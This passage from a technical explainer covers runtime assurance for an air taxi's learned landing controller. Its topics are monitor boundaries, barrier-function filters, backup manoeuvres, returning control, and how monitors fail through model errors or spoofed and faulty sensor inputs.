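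Peterson's team put the two-second limit into the safe region itself, whereas in the general procedure the safe region does not depend on either controller and recovery time is used only to define the recoverable region. The monitor should switch at the same point either way, because the time still needed to reach a hover shrinks as the recovery proceeds, so an aircraft that meets the limit at the start meets it throughout. But an aircraft can now be outside the safe region without being in danger, for example if it is in open air and needs 2.1 seconds to stop. Changing the backup controller can also alter the safe region, which was supposed to be independent of it.

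The team also simulated a failure that shows why the permitted region is necessary. The aircraft starts in the recoverable region, and the landing function commands full acceleration forwards and down. The monitor detects the problem a tenth of a second later and switches, but the aircraft has already entered vortex ring state.

### The distances in one dimension

A simplified calculation shows how far apart the boundaries are. It assumes that the aircraft flies level and straight at the wall, so vortex ring state is not a factor. Peterson and colleagues limited horizontal acceleration and braking to 64.4 feet per second squared, or 2 g. The calculation uses a speed of 37.24 feet per second (about 22 knots), which is the team's unit for scaling speeds and not an approach speed they specified.

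If the backup brakes as hard as it can, it stops the aircraft in:

37.24² / (2 × 64.4) = 10.8 feet

The aircraft must stay 100 feet from the wall, so it is recoverable down to about 110.8 feet.

The monitor has to act earlier, because the landing function could accelerate towards the wall for 0.1 seconds before the next check. In that time the aircraft would cover 4.0 feet and reach 43.68 feet per second. It would then need 14.8 feet to stop. The total is 18.9 feet, so the monitor must act at about 118.9 feet.

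If the monitor instead waited until the edge of the recoverable region to take control, the aircraft could be at 111 feet and the monitor would let the landing function continue. After a tenth of a second of full acceleration, the backup would stop the aircraft only 92 feet from the wall.

For a speed v and an acceleration limit a, the monitor must act at this distance:

100 + v²/(2a) + 2vτ + aτ²

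The first two terms give the edge of the recoverable region, and the last two are the price of checking at intervals. At other speeds, the boundaries are as follows:

| Speed towards the wall (feet per second) | Recoverable down to (feet) | Monitor must act at (feet) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100.8 | 103.4 |
| 20 | 103.1 | 107.7 |
| 37.24 | 110.8 | 118.9 |
| 60 | 128.0 | 140.6 |

The height at which the monitor must act depends heavily on the design. With a check every half second, it would have to act at 164 feet. If the backup took the full two seconds to stop, for the passengers' sake, the aircraft would be recoverable only down to 137 feet, and the monitor would have to act at about 148. A trusted limiter that held the landing function's acceleration to half a g would lower the original 118.9 feet to 115.5.

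The real distances would probably be longer, because even the team's three-quantity model treats the aircraft as a single point that responds instantly. It leaves out aerodynamics, motor delay and the behaviour of the control layers between a speed command and the rotors. A real project would have to include all of these.

### Fitting the boundary before flight

Searching for the worst command takes too many simulations for the monitor to finish in the tenth of a second it has. Peterson's team therefore did the search in advance. From many starting states, they simulated the worst command for 0.1 seconds, let the backup recover, and recorded the smallest margin during each run. They then fitted a sum of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of curves, to the results. In flight, the monitor only has to put the two speeds and the distance into the fitted formula and check the sign of the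 result.

The team added terms and simulations until the mean squared error was below one part in 10,000. A fit with a low average error can still have the wrong sign close to the boundary. Engineers can force the fit to have the right sign at every state they simulated, but not at the states in between, so somebody still has to validate the boundary.

Reachability analysis addresses the states between sampled flights by calculating a set that contains every state the aircraft could reach. Engineers can work backwards from the unsafe states to find every state from which the backup would fail. The remaining states form the recoverable region.

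According to *Recoverability, Not Invariance* (Berrueta, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), the exact method, Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, requires a model that engineers can trust everywhere and an amount of calculation that grows exponentially with the number of state variables. On a grid with 100 steps for each variable, the three variables in the landing example give a million points. Position and speed in three dimensions make six variables and a trillion points, without including roll, pitch or the rotors. Methods that need less calculation use a simpler set inside the true one, which is safe but leaves the learned controller fewer states to operate in.

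### Predicting the recovery in flight

The monitor can also do without a stored map of the recoverable region. Hobbs and colleagues describe an algorithm that tests one command at a time:

1. Predict the state the aircraft will reach if the learned controller's command goes through.
2. Simulate the backup taking over from there.
3. Accept the command if the simulated recovery stays within the limits and ends in a small set of states already known to be safe, such as a hover. Otherwise use the backup.

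Engineers still have to identify the small final set beforehand, but this is much easier than mapping the whole recoverable region. The method also handles changes in the environment better. If a crane goes up beside the landing site, the monitor needs only the crane's position, whereas a stored boundary may need recalculating.

The monitor can also take control later, because it tests the command the learned controller has issued instead of assuming the worst one. In the one-dimensional example, a landing function that held its speed could continue down to about 114.5 feet instead of 118.9. This is valid only if the command cannot change before the next check.

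Small errors in the measured state or the model grow as the simulated recovery gets longer. The simulation also checks only separate points along the path, so the aircraft could break a limit between two of them. Hobbs and colleagues consider checking separate points good enough for most practical purposes, and suggest smaller steps or extra margin where it is not. Real-time reachability analysis covers the uncertainty by predicting a set of possible futures, but according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, it has to fit within the computing time available on board.

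The checking interval can vary. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a learned controller chooses both its command and how long to wait before the next one. The monitor predicts a safety-critical angle over the whole wait and hands over to the backup if it exceeds a threshold, so the controller can wait a long time only when the system is well away from danger. The threshold is below the angle at which the backup would apply its maximum force, so the backup always has some force in reserve.

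Berrueta and colleagues combine work done before flight with a quick check during it. They calculate a tube of states around a planned recovery path, within which the backup provably converges on the path. In flight, the monitor works out how much of the tube is left:

margin = E − V − τV′ − ½Lτ²

V measures how far the vehicle is from the recovery path, and E is the value of V at the edge of the tube. V′ is how fast V is growing under the untrusted controller, and L is a limit on how quickly that rate can change. If the margin is zero or more, the vehicle will still be in the tube τ seconds later. As in the wall example, the monitor allows for the present position, the present rate of approach and the worst possible change before the next check.

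Their monitor can switch to the backup before the last safe moment. It looks for a good time to switch while the vehicle is still in the tube, taking into account how abruptly the commands would change. Any time in that interval is safe, so a poor choice reduces only performance. The guarantee holds as long as wind and modelling errors push the vehicle outwards no faster than the backup can pull it back. The team has used the method on a full-size racing car in the rain.

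### Learning when to switch

*Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (Lazarus, Lopez and Kochenderfer, 2020) describes a switching rule that a computer learned by trial and error. The rule was for a simulated six-rotor drone that had to stay inside a box of airspace in randomly varying wind. The drone's backup turned off the motors and opened a parachute, ending the flight. Without a monitor, the drone left the box about a quarter of the time.

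Training penalized the rule by 1 for letting the drone leave the box and by an adjustable amount for opening the parachute. Raising the parachute penalty made the rule intervene less often. The simulator tracked more than 250 variables, but the rule used only the distances to the edges of the box, the drone's velocity, the wind and whether the parachute was already open. It multiplied each by a learned weight and added up the results. The team avoided a neural network because the rule must be verified, and a network would be hard to verify.

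Training was difficult because opening the parachute could not be undone. Reinforcement learning needs to try random actions, but a flight has hundreds or thousands of steps, and one random deployment ends it. At first the parachute opened on every flight, so the rule never learned the value of completing a mission. The team solved this by starting training with flights in which a simple rule opened the parachute at a fixed distance from the edge.

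The learned rule then kept the drone in the box more often than the fixed-distance rule for the same rate of deployments, across the whole range of settings. The test covered only one simulated mission, and the fixed distance was a weak baseline because it ignored speed. In the wall example, a fixed threshold would stop an aircraft moving at 5 feet per second at 118.9 feet, although it could safely continue to about 102 feet. A fair comparison would use a boundary that accounts for speed, like the one for the eCRM-001. A weighted sum also cannot reproduce that boundary exactly, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed.

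Miller and colleagues used neural networks. They wanted the untrusted controller to fly as much as possible, so they rewarded each step it spent in control and penalized accidents very heavily. They proved that if a safe switching rule exists and the penalty is large enough, the rule that earns the most reward is safe. With their settings, the formula for the penalty gives roughly 1,500 times the reward for one step in most scenarios.

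The proof applies to the best possible rule, which training may not find. The team tested the networks after each round of training, discarded any that caused an accident and kept the best of the rest. The evidence for the chosen network therefore comes from testing and is much weaker than a proof.

They compared the result with a monitor that used reachability analysis to predict the untrusted controller's path. The untrusted controllers were ordinary hand-written ones. The shares below are averages over 100 randomised runs of each scenario, and the decision times come from separate runs on a computer with a 2.4 GHz processor:

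| Simulated scenario | Untrusted controller in charge: learned rule | Untrusted controller in charge: reachability | Decision time: learned rule | Decision time: reachability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 65% | 20% | 4 ms | 5–11 ms |
| Vehicle following a turning leader | 57% | 7% | 3–4 ms | 38–40 ms |
| The same, with an obstacle | 53% | 78% | 3–4 ms | 92–97 ms |
| Aircraft following a leader among obstacles | 89% | 48% | 3–4 ms | 178–193 ms |
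| Four vehicles following a leader | 47% | 54% | 6 ms | 876 ms |

Neither method caused an accident in the 100 randomised runs. The learned rule gave the untrusted controller much more time in three scenarios and less in the other two, which the team attributed to training that found a safe rule but not the best one. For the eCRM-001, reachability analysis for a single aircraft would miss the 0.1-second deadline on that computer, while the network would meet it easily.

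In the separate runs, the reachability monitor allowed a violation in one variation of the car-following scenario, and a simpler monitor based on simulation allowed violations in two. This is odd because car following was the only scenario in which the team had worked out the recoverable region exactly, and using that region in the comparison should, in theory, have prevented any violation. The cars may have started outside the region, but the team did not discuss this.

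A more basic objection to learning the rule this way is that it can make the safety argument depend on the untrusted controller. Miller's team point out that switching at the edge of the recoverable region can be too cautious, and give an example in which only the untrusted controller can bring the system back from a certain state. A rule based on the recoverable region never lets the system enter that state, while the best rule does and relies on the untrusted controller to recover. Certifying a network as part of a level A monitor is also difficult, so the learned rule looks more useful for showing how much performance a cautious boundary gives up than for replacing one.

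### The cost of switching too early

Time in control is only a rough measure of that loss. When Miller and colleagues rewarded the car for staying in position behind the leader, the learned rule used the untrusted controller 6 per cent of the time, yet the car followed slightly more closely than under a rule that maximised that controller's use. A better measure is how much worse the aircraft does its job after an early switch. An air taxi, for example, has to be landed by hand and hovers for longer.

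Hobbs and colleagues describe a 1995 study of how early the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System for US fighters could take control without annoying pilots. Pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable. From their ratings, engineers working on the system concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which the aircraft could still clear the ground. Pilots can also select a mode with smaller safety buffers for low flying, but it gives less protection.

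By this standard, the eCRM-001's monitor intervenes early. In the one-dimensional example, the aircraft could avoid hitting the wall by starting to brake 10.8 feet away, but the monitor acts at 118.9 feet, which is 2.9 seconds earlier at constant speed. The allowance for the worst command accounts for only about 0.2 seconds of this. Nearly all the rest comes from the 100-foot separation, which Peterson's team chose for the example without deriving it. With that separation, the aircraft could not land automatically on a pad between two walls unless they were more than 200 feet apart. Air-taxi passengers may well want more room than fighter pilots do, but a developer who needs smaller sites would gain far more by justifying a shorter separation than by making the monitor faster.

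## What should the aircraft do once the monitor intervenes?

In the wall example, the monitor takes control about 119 feet from the wall, and the backup controller brakes the eCRM-001 to a hover. This prevents the collision but leaves the aircraft hovering on battery power with passengers aboard. The backup controller has to bring it to a state where it can safely stay until a person or another system finishes the flight.

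### What the backup must achieve

Whenever the monitor might call on the backup, the aircraft must be in the recoverable region, the set of states from which the backup can bring it to safety, and it must then stay safe. Hobbs and colleagues note that resting states often form a region with no volume, so the smallest disturbance pushes a vehicle out of it. For example, any gust moves an aircraft out of a hover at exactly zero speed. The backup must therefore keep correcting for disturbances after it has stopped the aircraft, and engineers have to show that these corrections work.

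The backup must also have a command ready, and the aircraft must be in a condition to carry it out. The requirements for the US fighters' Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) prohibit a recovery during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a supporting subsystem has failed, so the pilot flies without its protection in these conditions. A developer whose safety argument depends on the backup has to keep the learned controller from operating in conditions where the backup is unavailable.

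The backup must keep working through the failure that disabled the learned controller. For example, if a satellite navigation outage disrupts the landing function, a backup that hovers by holding zero ground speed will also fail if it measures that speed with the same satellite receiver. A simpler backup could hold the aircraft level using attitude sensors alone, but the aircraft would then drift with the wind. This may be acceptable in open air but not beside a wall.

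Hobbs and colleagues distinguish recovery controllers, which handle an emergency and return control as soon as possible, from reversionary controllers, which complete the rest of the task at lower performance. In the eCRM-001, the hover serves as the recovery controller, and the pilot fills the reversionary role by landing the aircraft.

### Hover, climb, divert or land

Four manoeuvres could serve as an air taxi's backup:

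| Backup | What it needs | When it stops being safe |
|---|---|---|
| Hover | Enough working rotors and battery charge | The battery runs low, the wind is too strong, or something moves into the same space |
| Level off and climb | Enough power or airspeed, and clear air above | The aircraft is too slow for its wing and lacks rotor lift, or there is an obstacle or traffic overhead |
| Divert | A checked route and an available landing site | The remaining charge will not cover the route, or the site becomes blocked |
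| Forced landing | Clear ground within reach | There are people or obstacles below |

Hovering suits the last part of a landing, when the aircraft is slow and close to the pad, but it uses a lot of energy. The eCRM-001's weight and Peterson and colleagues' estimate of its rotor airflow imply that a hover takes at least about 260 kilowatts before any losses, or more than 4 kilowatt-hours a minute. The landing function should therefore start an approach only if the aircraft has enough charge for the approach, an interruption and a manual landing.

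Some vehicles have a better resting state. In *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021) used elliptical paths around another spacecraft as parking orbits. In their model, a spacecraft can follow such a path indefinitely without using fuel.

An aeroplane in forward flight cannot stop, so its backup may level off, climb and circle. At the eCRM-001's cruising speed of 130 knots and a bank of 30 degrees, the circle is about a mile across, and a city may not have that much free space at low altitude. The wing stalls at 80 knots, so the rotors have to take over from it during the transition to a hover, which takes 86 seconds on an average flight. For each part of that transition, the backup needs a rule for whether to speed up again or continue to the hover.

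Diverting can finish the flight when the pad is unusable, but a planner that finds a route around obstacles may be as hard to verify as the landing function. Hobbs and colleagues describe how to use such a planner without verifying it. The planner proposes routes, and a trusted monitor tests each one by simulation before accepting it. If the planner fails to produce another acceptable route, the aircraft follows the last accepted one to its end. The check is reliable only if the monitor has accurate information about obstacles and remaining charge.

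A forced landing is for an aircraft that cannot stay in the air or reach a proper landing site. It may sacrifice the aircraft to save people. The system needs either a trusted map of clear places or a trusted way to detect people on the ground, which is hard to build.

A backup can also choose from several manoeuvres. The F-16's ground collision system uses only one, a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up, while a related system for avoiding other aircraft considers nine. A popular rule is to wait until only one manoeuvre would still work and then fly it. This lets the learned controller keep control for longer, because an aircraft that can no longer brake in time may still be able to turn. But engineers have to verify every manoeuvre, and the aircraft has no alternative if the last one fails. The single F-16 manoeuvre also has the advantage of matching what pilots learn in training.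 Hobbs and colleagues report that this familiarity made pilots view the system very favourably.

### Correcting the command instead of replacing it

The runtime assurance module in the "Have Leash" design is a filter, which corrects the learned controller's command instead of replacing it. At each step, a filter solves this problem:

minimise (u − u_L)², subject to dB/dt + αB ≥ 0

Here u_L is the learned controller's command and u is the command that reaches the aircraft. B is a control barrier function, a formula that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its edge and negative outside. dB/dt is the rate at which B changes under the command u, and the positive number α limits how quickly B may fall. B may fall quickly when the aircraft is far inside the set but may not fall at all at the edge, so the aircraft cannot leave the set.

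This works only if some available command satisfies the condition in every state in the set. For the landing beside a wall, a barrier based on distance alone would fail. An acceleration command changes the aircraft's speed immediately but its distance only later, so the filter could not influence dB/dt. The barrier has to include the stopping distance:

B = (d − 100) − v²/(2a)

The distance to the wall is d, the speed towards it is v, and a is the braking limit of 64.4 feet per second squared. The condition then limits the acceleration towards the wall to a(αB/v − 1). At 120 feet and 37.24 feet per second, with α set to 2 per second, this gives:

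B = 20 − 10.77 = 9.23, so u ≤ 64.4 × (2 × 9.23/37.24 − 1) = −32.5

If the landing function commands a steady speed (u_L = 0), the filter overrides the command and brakes at 32.5 feet per second squared, which is about 1 g, or half the maximum. At 130 feet the filter would have left the command unchanged, and at 110.8 feet it would have required full braking.

α determines how gradual the correction is. Given the same steady-speed command, the filter starts braking at 148 feet if α is 1, 129 feet if it is 2 and 118 feet if it is 5, and the later it starts, the harder it has to brake. The mathematics assumes continuous correction, so a filter that updates ten times a second needs some extra margin.

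Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle that was commanded to keep accelerating towards an obstacle. The switching designs jumped from full acceleration to full braking, while the filters intervened gradually. The filters were slightly more cautious because α restricts the vehicle before it reaches the edge of the safe region.

**Computation.** Dunlap's team compared switches and filters on a simulated spacecraft that approached another from almost 10 kilometres away and had to slow down as it got closer. Each type came in two versions. One used a safe set that the team had worked out beforehand, and the other predicted the backup's path during the flight. These are the average computing times over 100 simulations, as multiples of the fastest:

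| | Safe set worked out beforehand | Backup's path predicted in flight |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | 1.00 | 11.31 |
| Filter | 3.25 | 13.33 |

Predicting the path added much more computing time than solving the optimisation did. The ratios could differ for an air taxi, because Dunlap and colleagues predicted only five seconds ahead and used a simple model of the spacecraft's motion.

A switch is easier to certify than a filter because its logic is simple and test pilots can fly the backup manoeuvre in advance. A filter can produce commands that nobody has flown, so engineers must verify the solver, its timing and its model of how commands affect the aircraft. They still need a backup for when the solver finds no acceptable command. ASTM's five-part architecture selects one controller at a time, although Hobbs and colleagues thought the second edition of the standard could allow filters.

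A filter can also prolong a landing that cannot succeed. If a planning error keeps directing the aircraft at the wall, the filter will hold it about 100 feet away until the battery runs down. Switching to the backup after a set period of continuous correction would prevent this.

For a first certified air taxi, a switch looks like a better choice than a filter, because the developer needs a verified backup with either one. The developer could add a filter later to reduce the number of full takeovers.

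### When monitors call for different manoeuvres

An air taxi may need to avoid terrain, other aircraft and forbidden airspace at the same time. NASA Armstrong's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) addresses such cases with separate monitors. Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, favour several simple monitors over one complex one, partly because simple monitors are easier to verify.

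Each EVAA monitor requests a type of manoeuvre and reports the consequence at stake. A selector called the "Moral Compass" chooses the request with the highest consequence, and another component translates it into commands for an existing autopilot, so the monitors need no autopilots of their own. Rules of behaviour set out when safety takes priority over the mission and when human life takes priority over the aircraft.

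Avoiding the ground ranks above respecting an airspace limit. If an aircraft is about to hit the ground and cross a geofence, a virtual boundary around permitted airspace, EVAA might avoid the ground first and deal with the boundary afterwards. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the aircraft may cross the boundary in the meantime, which may or may not be acceptable. Crossing into an airport's approach path would be much more serious than crossing over an empty field.

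Hook and Skoog included a forced landing system but gave it no fixed priority. They also added a second switch for when the system's integrity degrades, and wanted the safety monitors to keep working in an emergency. An aircraft gliding towards a field could then still avoid a building on the way. But the ground collision monitor would need to distinguish the intended landing from a crash, or it would command a climb just before touchdown. Auto GCAS avoids this problem by not activating during landings.

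The ranking also depends on who is aboard. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, appears to classify a collision with another aircraft as loss of life and a collision with the ground as loss of property. That makes sense for NASA's small uncrewed test aircraft, but an air taxi that hits the ground can kill its passengers. An air-taxi developer would have to use the consequences identified in its own hazard assessment.

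The selector needs an estimate of how much time each danger leaves, because the severity of the consequences doesn't always settle a conflict. For example, a wall two seconds away and a battery with two minutes of charge both threaten lives, but the aircraft can avoid the wall and then land.

An integrated system looks for one manoeuvre that avoids all the dangers at once. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, for example, rejects any manoeuvre that would avoid another aircraft but hit the ground. Integration can produce better manoeuvres, but Hobbs and colleagues warn that it greatly increases cost and development time. Skoog's design for the second phase of EVAA is a possible compromise, in which the selector also receives a list of manoeuvres that are not viable, graded by consequence. The selector could then avoid crossing the geofence whenever another manoeuvre would also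 keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

### Giving control back

An "unlatched" system returns control as soon as the condition that triggered the takeover clears. In the wall example, this would give the passengers a violent ride. Suppose the monitor takes over at 118.9 feet while the landing function keeps commanding full acceleration towards the wall. After a tenth of a second of braking, the aircraft is 115.5 feet away and has slowed to 30.8 feet per second. At that speed the monitor doesn't need to act until the aircraft is 114.2 feet away, so it returns control. The landing function accelerates again, and a tenth of a second later the aircraft is 112.1 feet away at its original speed, so the monitor has to take over again.

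The aircraft stays recoverable throughout, but the command has gone from 2 g of braking to 2 g of acceleration and back in a fifth of a second. This rapid switching, called chattering, can wear out actuators, disrupt other equipment and alarm passengers. It also appeared when Dunlap and colleagues simulated the switching design that predicted the backup's path.

One remedy is hysteresis, which requires a larger margin to return control than to take it away. If the eCRM-001 had to be 10 feet beyond the takeover distance before the landing function could resume, the backup would stop the aircraft about 108 feet from the wall and remain in control.

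A "latched" system keeps the backup in control until the aircraft meets a separate release condition. Auto GCAS, for example, holds its manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Other systems follow the backup's path for a fixed time, wait for a particular state, or require a person to assess the problem and return control. Some require an operator to supervise a computer reset first.

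A release condition based only on the aircraft's state does not account for why the monitor intervened. The landing function can reasonably try again if a gust pushed the aircraft towards the wall, but if the planner's estimate of the wall's position was wrong, it will probably repeat the error from the same place. A cautious rule for the eCRM-001 would automatically return control to the landing function once after a brief disturbance and leave any further return to the pilot.

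Dunlap and colleagues arrange the responses in stages. Plan A is the ordinary controller. Plan B is an unlatched switch or filter that can intervene often and briefly. If Plan B is insufficient, a fault impairs it, or an operator wants time to investigate, Plan C latches the backup until a specified condition is met. Plan D is meant only to prevent complete loss. For a spacecraft, this can mean pointing its solar panels at the Sun and its antenna at the Earth. For an air taxi, the equivalent would be a forced landing.

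### The pilot as part of the backup

Peterson and colleagues considered it reasonable for the first air taxis to change suddenly to a less automated mode because their pilots will be highly trained, provided that the pilots know how the change works and the aircraft announces it. The safety case for the eCRM-001's hover therefore depends partly on pilot training, and a test of the backup should include the manual landing that follows.

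Auto GCAS shows how much authority a pilot may want over an automatic recovery. Its requirements, in order of priority, are to do no harm, not to interfere with the pilot, and to prevent collisions. The pilot can interrupt a recovery, start one manually or turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn it off after a single unnecessary pull-up.

Auto GCAS supervises a skilled pilot, whereas the eCRM-001's monitor supervises software that nobody fully trusts. The eCRM-001's pilot should be able to interrupt the backup to fly by hand, but not to give control back to the landing function while the aircraft is outside the permitted region, because that would defeat the purpose of the monitor.

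Peterson's team judged that later, less trained pilots were unlikely to recover the aircraft by hand after a failure. Research on control methods suggests that such pilots may do better if the stick commands speed and direction rather than roll and pitch angles. If so, the backup would have to keep the speed-control layer working, because these pilots may not be able to fly the aircraft if it falls back to attitude control.

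With no pilot aboard, the trusted backup has to land the aircraft or pass control to another trusted system that can, because stopping in a hover only delays the landing. It could descend slowly to a surveyed pad using trusted position and height sensors, without following the learned function's efficient route. It would also need a way to check that the pad is clear, and an alternative site in case it is not.

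The hazard assessment would change too, because a needless intervention would be more serious with nobody aboard to complete the landing. A remote operator could take over some of the pilot's decisions, such as choosing another pad. But the radio link might fail during the hover, so the aircraft would need to be able to land without the operator and have enough charge to do so after waiting for a reply.

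## How can the monitor itself fail, and how is it checked?

A backup controller helps only if the monitor switches to it in time. The eCRM-001's monitor could let the aircraft reach the wall for four reasons: its specification omits the hazard, its boundary comes from a model that does not match the aircraft, its inputs are wrong or late, or its code does not meet the specification. Engineers need a separate check for each, because even correct code can enforce a limit in the wrong place.

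### Hazards missing from the specification

A monitor enforces only the limits that somebody has written down. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports simulations in which faults made a car skip a required checkpoint or enter a restricted zone while otherwise driving safely. Without a monitor, the car entered the zone in 31 per cent of runs. A Simplex-style monitor that checked only for unsafe driving detected none of the faults, and the car entered the zone just as often.

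Another monitor included the mission's rules but checked only the car's current state. It detected 41 per cent of the faults, yet the car still entered the zone in 29 per cent of runs. Adding a hazard to the specification achieves little if the monitor detects the hazard only as it happens.

The eCRM-001's monitor has a similar gap. It tracks two speeds and a distance, so a planner that flew a smooth approach to the wrong rooftop would never cross the boundary.

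Brat and Pai recommend deriving the monitor's specification from aircraft-level requirements and assumptions that domain experts have validated, and from the safety analyses. Engineers can also run a specification before any flight code exists. Goodloe, Scott and Perez write in *An Assured Open-Source Framework for Runtime Verification* that Copilot, NASA's framework for generating monitors, includes an interpreter for this and tools that try to prove that a specification has the properties its writers expect. An engineer could use the interpreter to replay an approach to the wrong rooftop and see that no alarm sounds, but only after thinking of that case.

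### A boundary from the wrong model

The boundary beside the wall is calculated for a backup that can brake at 2 g. In the worst case, the backup takes over when the aircraft is 114.9 feet from the wall and moving at 43.7 feet per second. If a weak battery limits braking to 1.5 g, stopping takes 19.8 feet instead of 14.8, and the aircraft comes to rest about 95 feet from the wall. It has then left the safe region even though the monitor and backup both worked as designed.

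Test flights can check the monitor, but a test far from the boundary reveals little about where the boundary should be. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) describes a tool that builds a statistical model of where the system behaves safely, runs the simulation where another result would be most informative, and updates the model. The search concentrates on the edges of the safe region. This matters because each simulated taxi run took about three minutes, so a thousand runs would take more than two days. For the eCRM-001, such a search would run most of its simulations near the takeover distance, with different winds, loads and battery conditions.

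The model can also become inaccurate after the aircraft enters service. Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues propose monitoring the assumptions behind a safety argument and estimating how likely each one is to hold at the moment. The eCRM-001 could compare the braking it commands with the deceleration it measures, and block the start of an automatic landing if the two differ too much.

Some recent methods train a neural network to serve as a barrier function, which defines the safety boundary. Checking such a function in every possible state can take too much computation. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) instead check it during operation, over a region just ahead of the system's current state.

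Statistical versions of this idea can guarantee a limit on false alarms, but this is not the most useful guarantee for safety, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would also meet the limit. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) guarantees such a limit but measures the monitor's accuracy only by experiment. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) also guarantees one, and cautions that a low alarm rate does not establish that the learned boundary is valid.

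### Inputs that are wrong, late or tampered with

A monitor with a correct boundary can still fail if it has the wrong position for the aircraft or the obstacle. *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility* (Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues) describes a case that air taxis will face. Most airliners broadcast their positions over ADS-B. The broadcasts are precise, but a faulty or malicious transmitter can send a false position, so industry rules do not allow an aircraft to manoeuvre automatically based on an ADS-B position unless a second sensor has confirmed it.

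The confirming sensor measures the other aircraft's position directly. The two distances must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile (463 metres), the two altitudes to within 200 feet, and, beyond one nautical mile, the two bearings to within 45 degrees. The measurements must be taken within 250 milliseconds of each other, because two accurate positions from different moments can disagree. The check must succeed at least every ten seconds. In that time, two aircraft closing at 600 knots, the highest speed assumed in the rules, get 1.7 nautical miles closer.

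The monitor should respond when a check fails. The monitor in *Attack-Aware Intrusion Risk Monitoring for Aerial Surveillance via Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) reports both the estimated risk and the integrity of its inputs. A switch could use both, and select the backup when the estimated risk is low but the inputs are doubtful.

Deliberate tampering is harder to handle than random error. The guarantee that the backup takes over in time holds only if the monitor's inputs are trustworthy. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) proves that, for a class of systems, an attacker who controls enough measurements can make a safe path and an unsafe one look identical. A monitor that reads only those measurements must then either miss some dangers or intervene when there are none, whatever its computing power.

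Al-Eryani studied mobile radio networks, but two of the defences could apply to aircraft. One is to protect enough sensors to determine from them alone whether the system is safe, so that corrupting all the others does not defeat the monitor. The other is to assume the system is in the most dangerous state consistent with the readings. This avoids missed interventions but lets an attacker trigger needless ones.

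Encrypting or authenticating the messages solves only part of the problem. If somebody holds a large board beside the landing pad, the rangefinder will correctly report an obstacle, and its messages will pass every security check.

### One fault that defeats two parts

The risk budget assumed that the learned controller and the monitor fail independently. Without that assumption:

P(both fail) = P(controller fails) × P(monitor fails, given that the controller has failed)

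Anything the two parts share, such as a distance sensor or a power supply, can raise the last term. Brat and Pai recommend identifying and managing every dependency between the monitor and the system it watches. In practice, this means listing everything the two share and working out what happens if each item fails.

*GURU* (2026) cites experience with digital controls in nuclear plants, where the main common-cause concern is software faults present in every identical copy, and the established defence is to use different designs. But experiments have found that separately written versions of the same program do not fail independently, so different designs help less than multiplying their failure rates would suggest.

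A single error total can also depend on an assumption of independence. The rules for checking ADS-B allow for six sources of position error, each between 69 and 185 metres. Torens and colleagues give a total of 367 metres, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. This calculation is reasonable if the errors are unrelated. If one cause pushed all six to their limits in the same direction, the total would be 846 metres, nearly twice the difference that the check permits.

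### When the monitor depends on learned perception

Suppose the eCRM-001 uses a camera and a neural network to decide whether anyone is standing on the landing pad. A compass heading of 4,000 degrees is obviously wrong, but if the network reports that the pad is clear, the monitor can't tell from that report alone whether it is true. He and Schumann describe the same difficulty in taxiing, where every signal the monitor receives comes from the aircraft's own systems and none contains the true position.

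One kind of monitor, often a neural network itself, checks whether an image resembles those the monitored network was trained on. It can flag a snow-covered pad if the training images had no snow. But this resemblance is only loosely related to whether the monitored network's output is correct. That network may handle the snow well, and it may miss a person in grey overalls on grey concrete in an image that looks ordinary.

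Another approach is to check whether the output is plausible. A person reported on the pad should not vanish a tenth of a second later, and a vehicle should not jump 50 feet between images. Such rules are simple to verify, but they catch only inconsistent errors, so they would miss the error if the network failed to detect the person in every image.

Fenn and colleagues assess two methods from road vehicles that make a network's output more cautious:

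- **Enlarging the detected area.** Software expands the box that the network draws around an object, by an amount calculated from the network's accuracy in training, so that the box contains the whole object. This helps with a badly placed box, but software cannot enlarge a box that the network never drew.
- **Substituting a worst-case value.** If the network reports high uncertainty about a quantity, the system uses the most dangerous plausible value instead. This fails when the network is wrong but confident. Some versions also relax the margin when the situation appears less risky. Fenn's team considered this unlikely to be acceptable for critical aircraft functions, partly because judging the situation is itself a perception problem.

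A separate sensor offers more independence. Fenn and colleagues describe one that measures conditions known to impair the network, such as low light. A sensor could also observe the pad itself, for example with radar or a thermal camera.

According to Fenn's team, Jha and colleagues object that the monitor will have poorer sensors than the learned system, because developers will give the learned system the best cameras and the most computing power. The monitor will then overrule a system with better sensors, and many of these interventions will be unnecessary.

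The objection is convincing if both systems must perform the same task, but they may not have to. The landing function may need to distinguish a person from a suitcase and predict where the person will walk. The monitor only needs to detect whether anything is on the pad that should not be there. A simple radar might do that reliably even if it is useless for planning a path. It would also stop some landings because of a suitcase, which is acceptable if it happens rarely enough. The objection is much harder to answer for tasks that can't be simplified this way, such as reading a sign.

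Jha's team proposed that the monitor use the same sensors as the main system to build a model of the surroundings. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* develops a similar idea, in which perception, planning and monitoring share an explicit list of objects, with their positions and movements. Each entry records its uncertainty, when it was valid and the evidence for it, and the perception system can return "unknown". The monitor can then compare the planned descent with every object on the list and treat unobserved parts of the pad as occupied.

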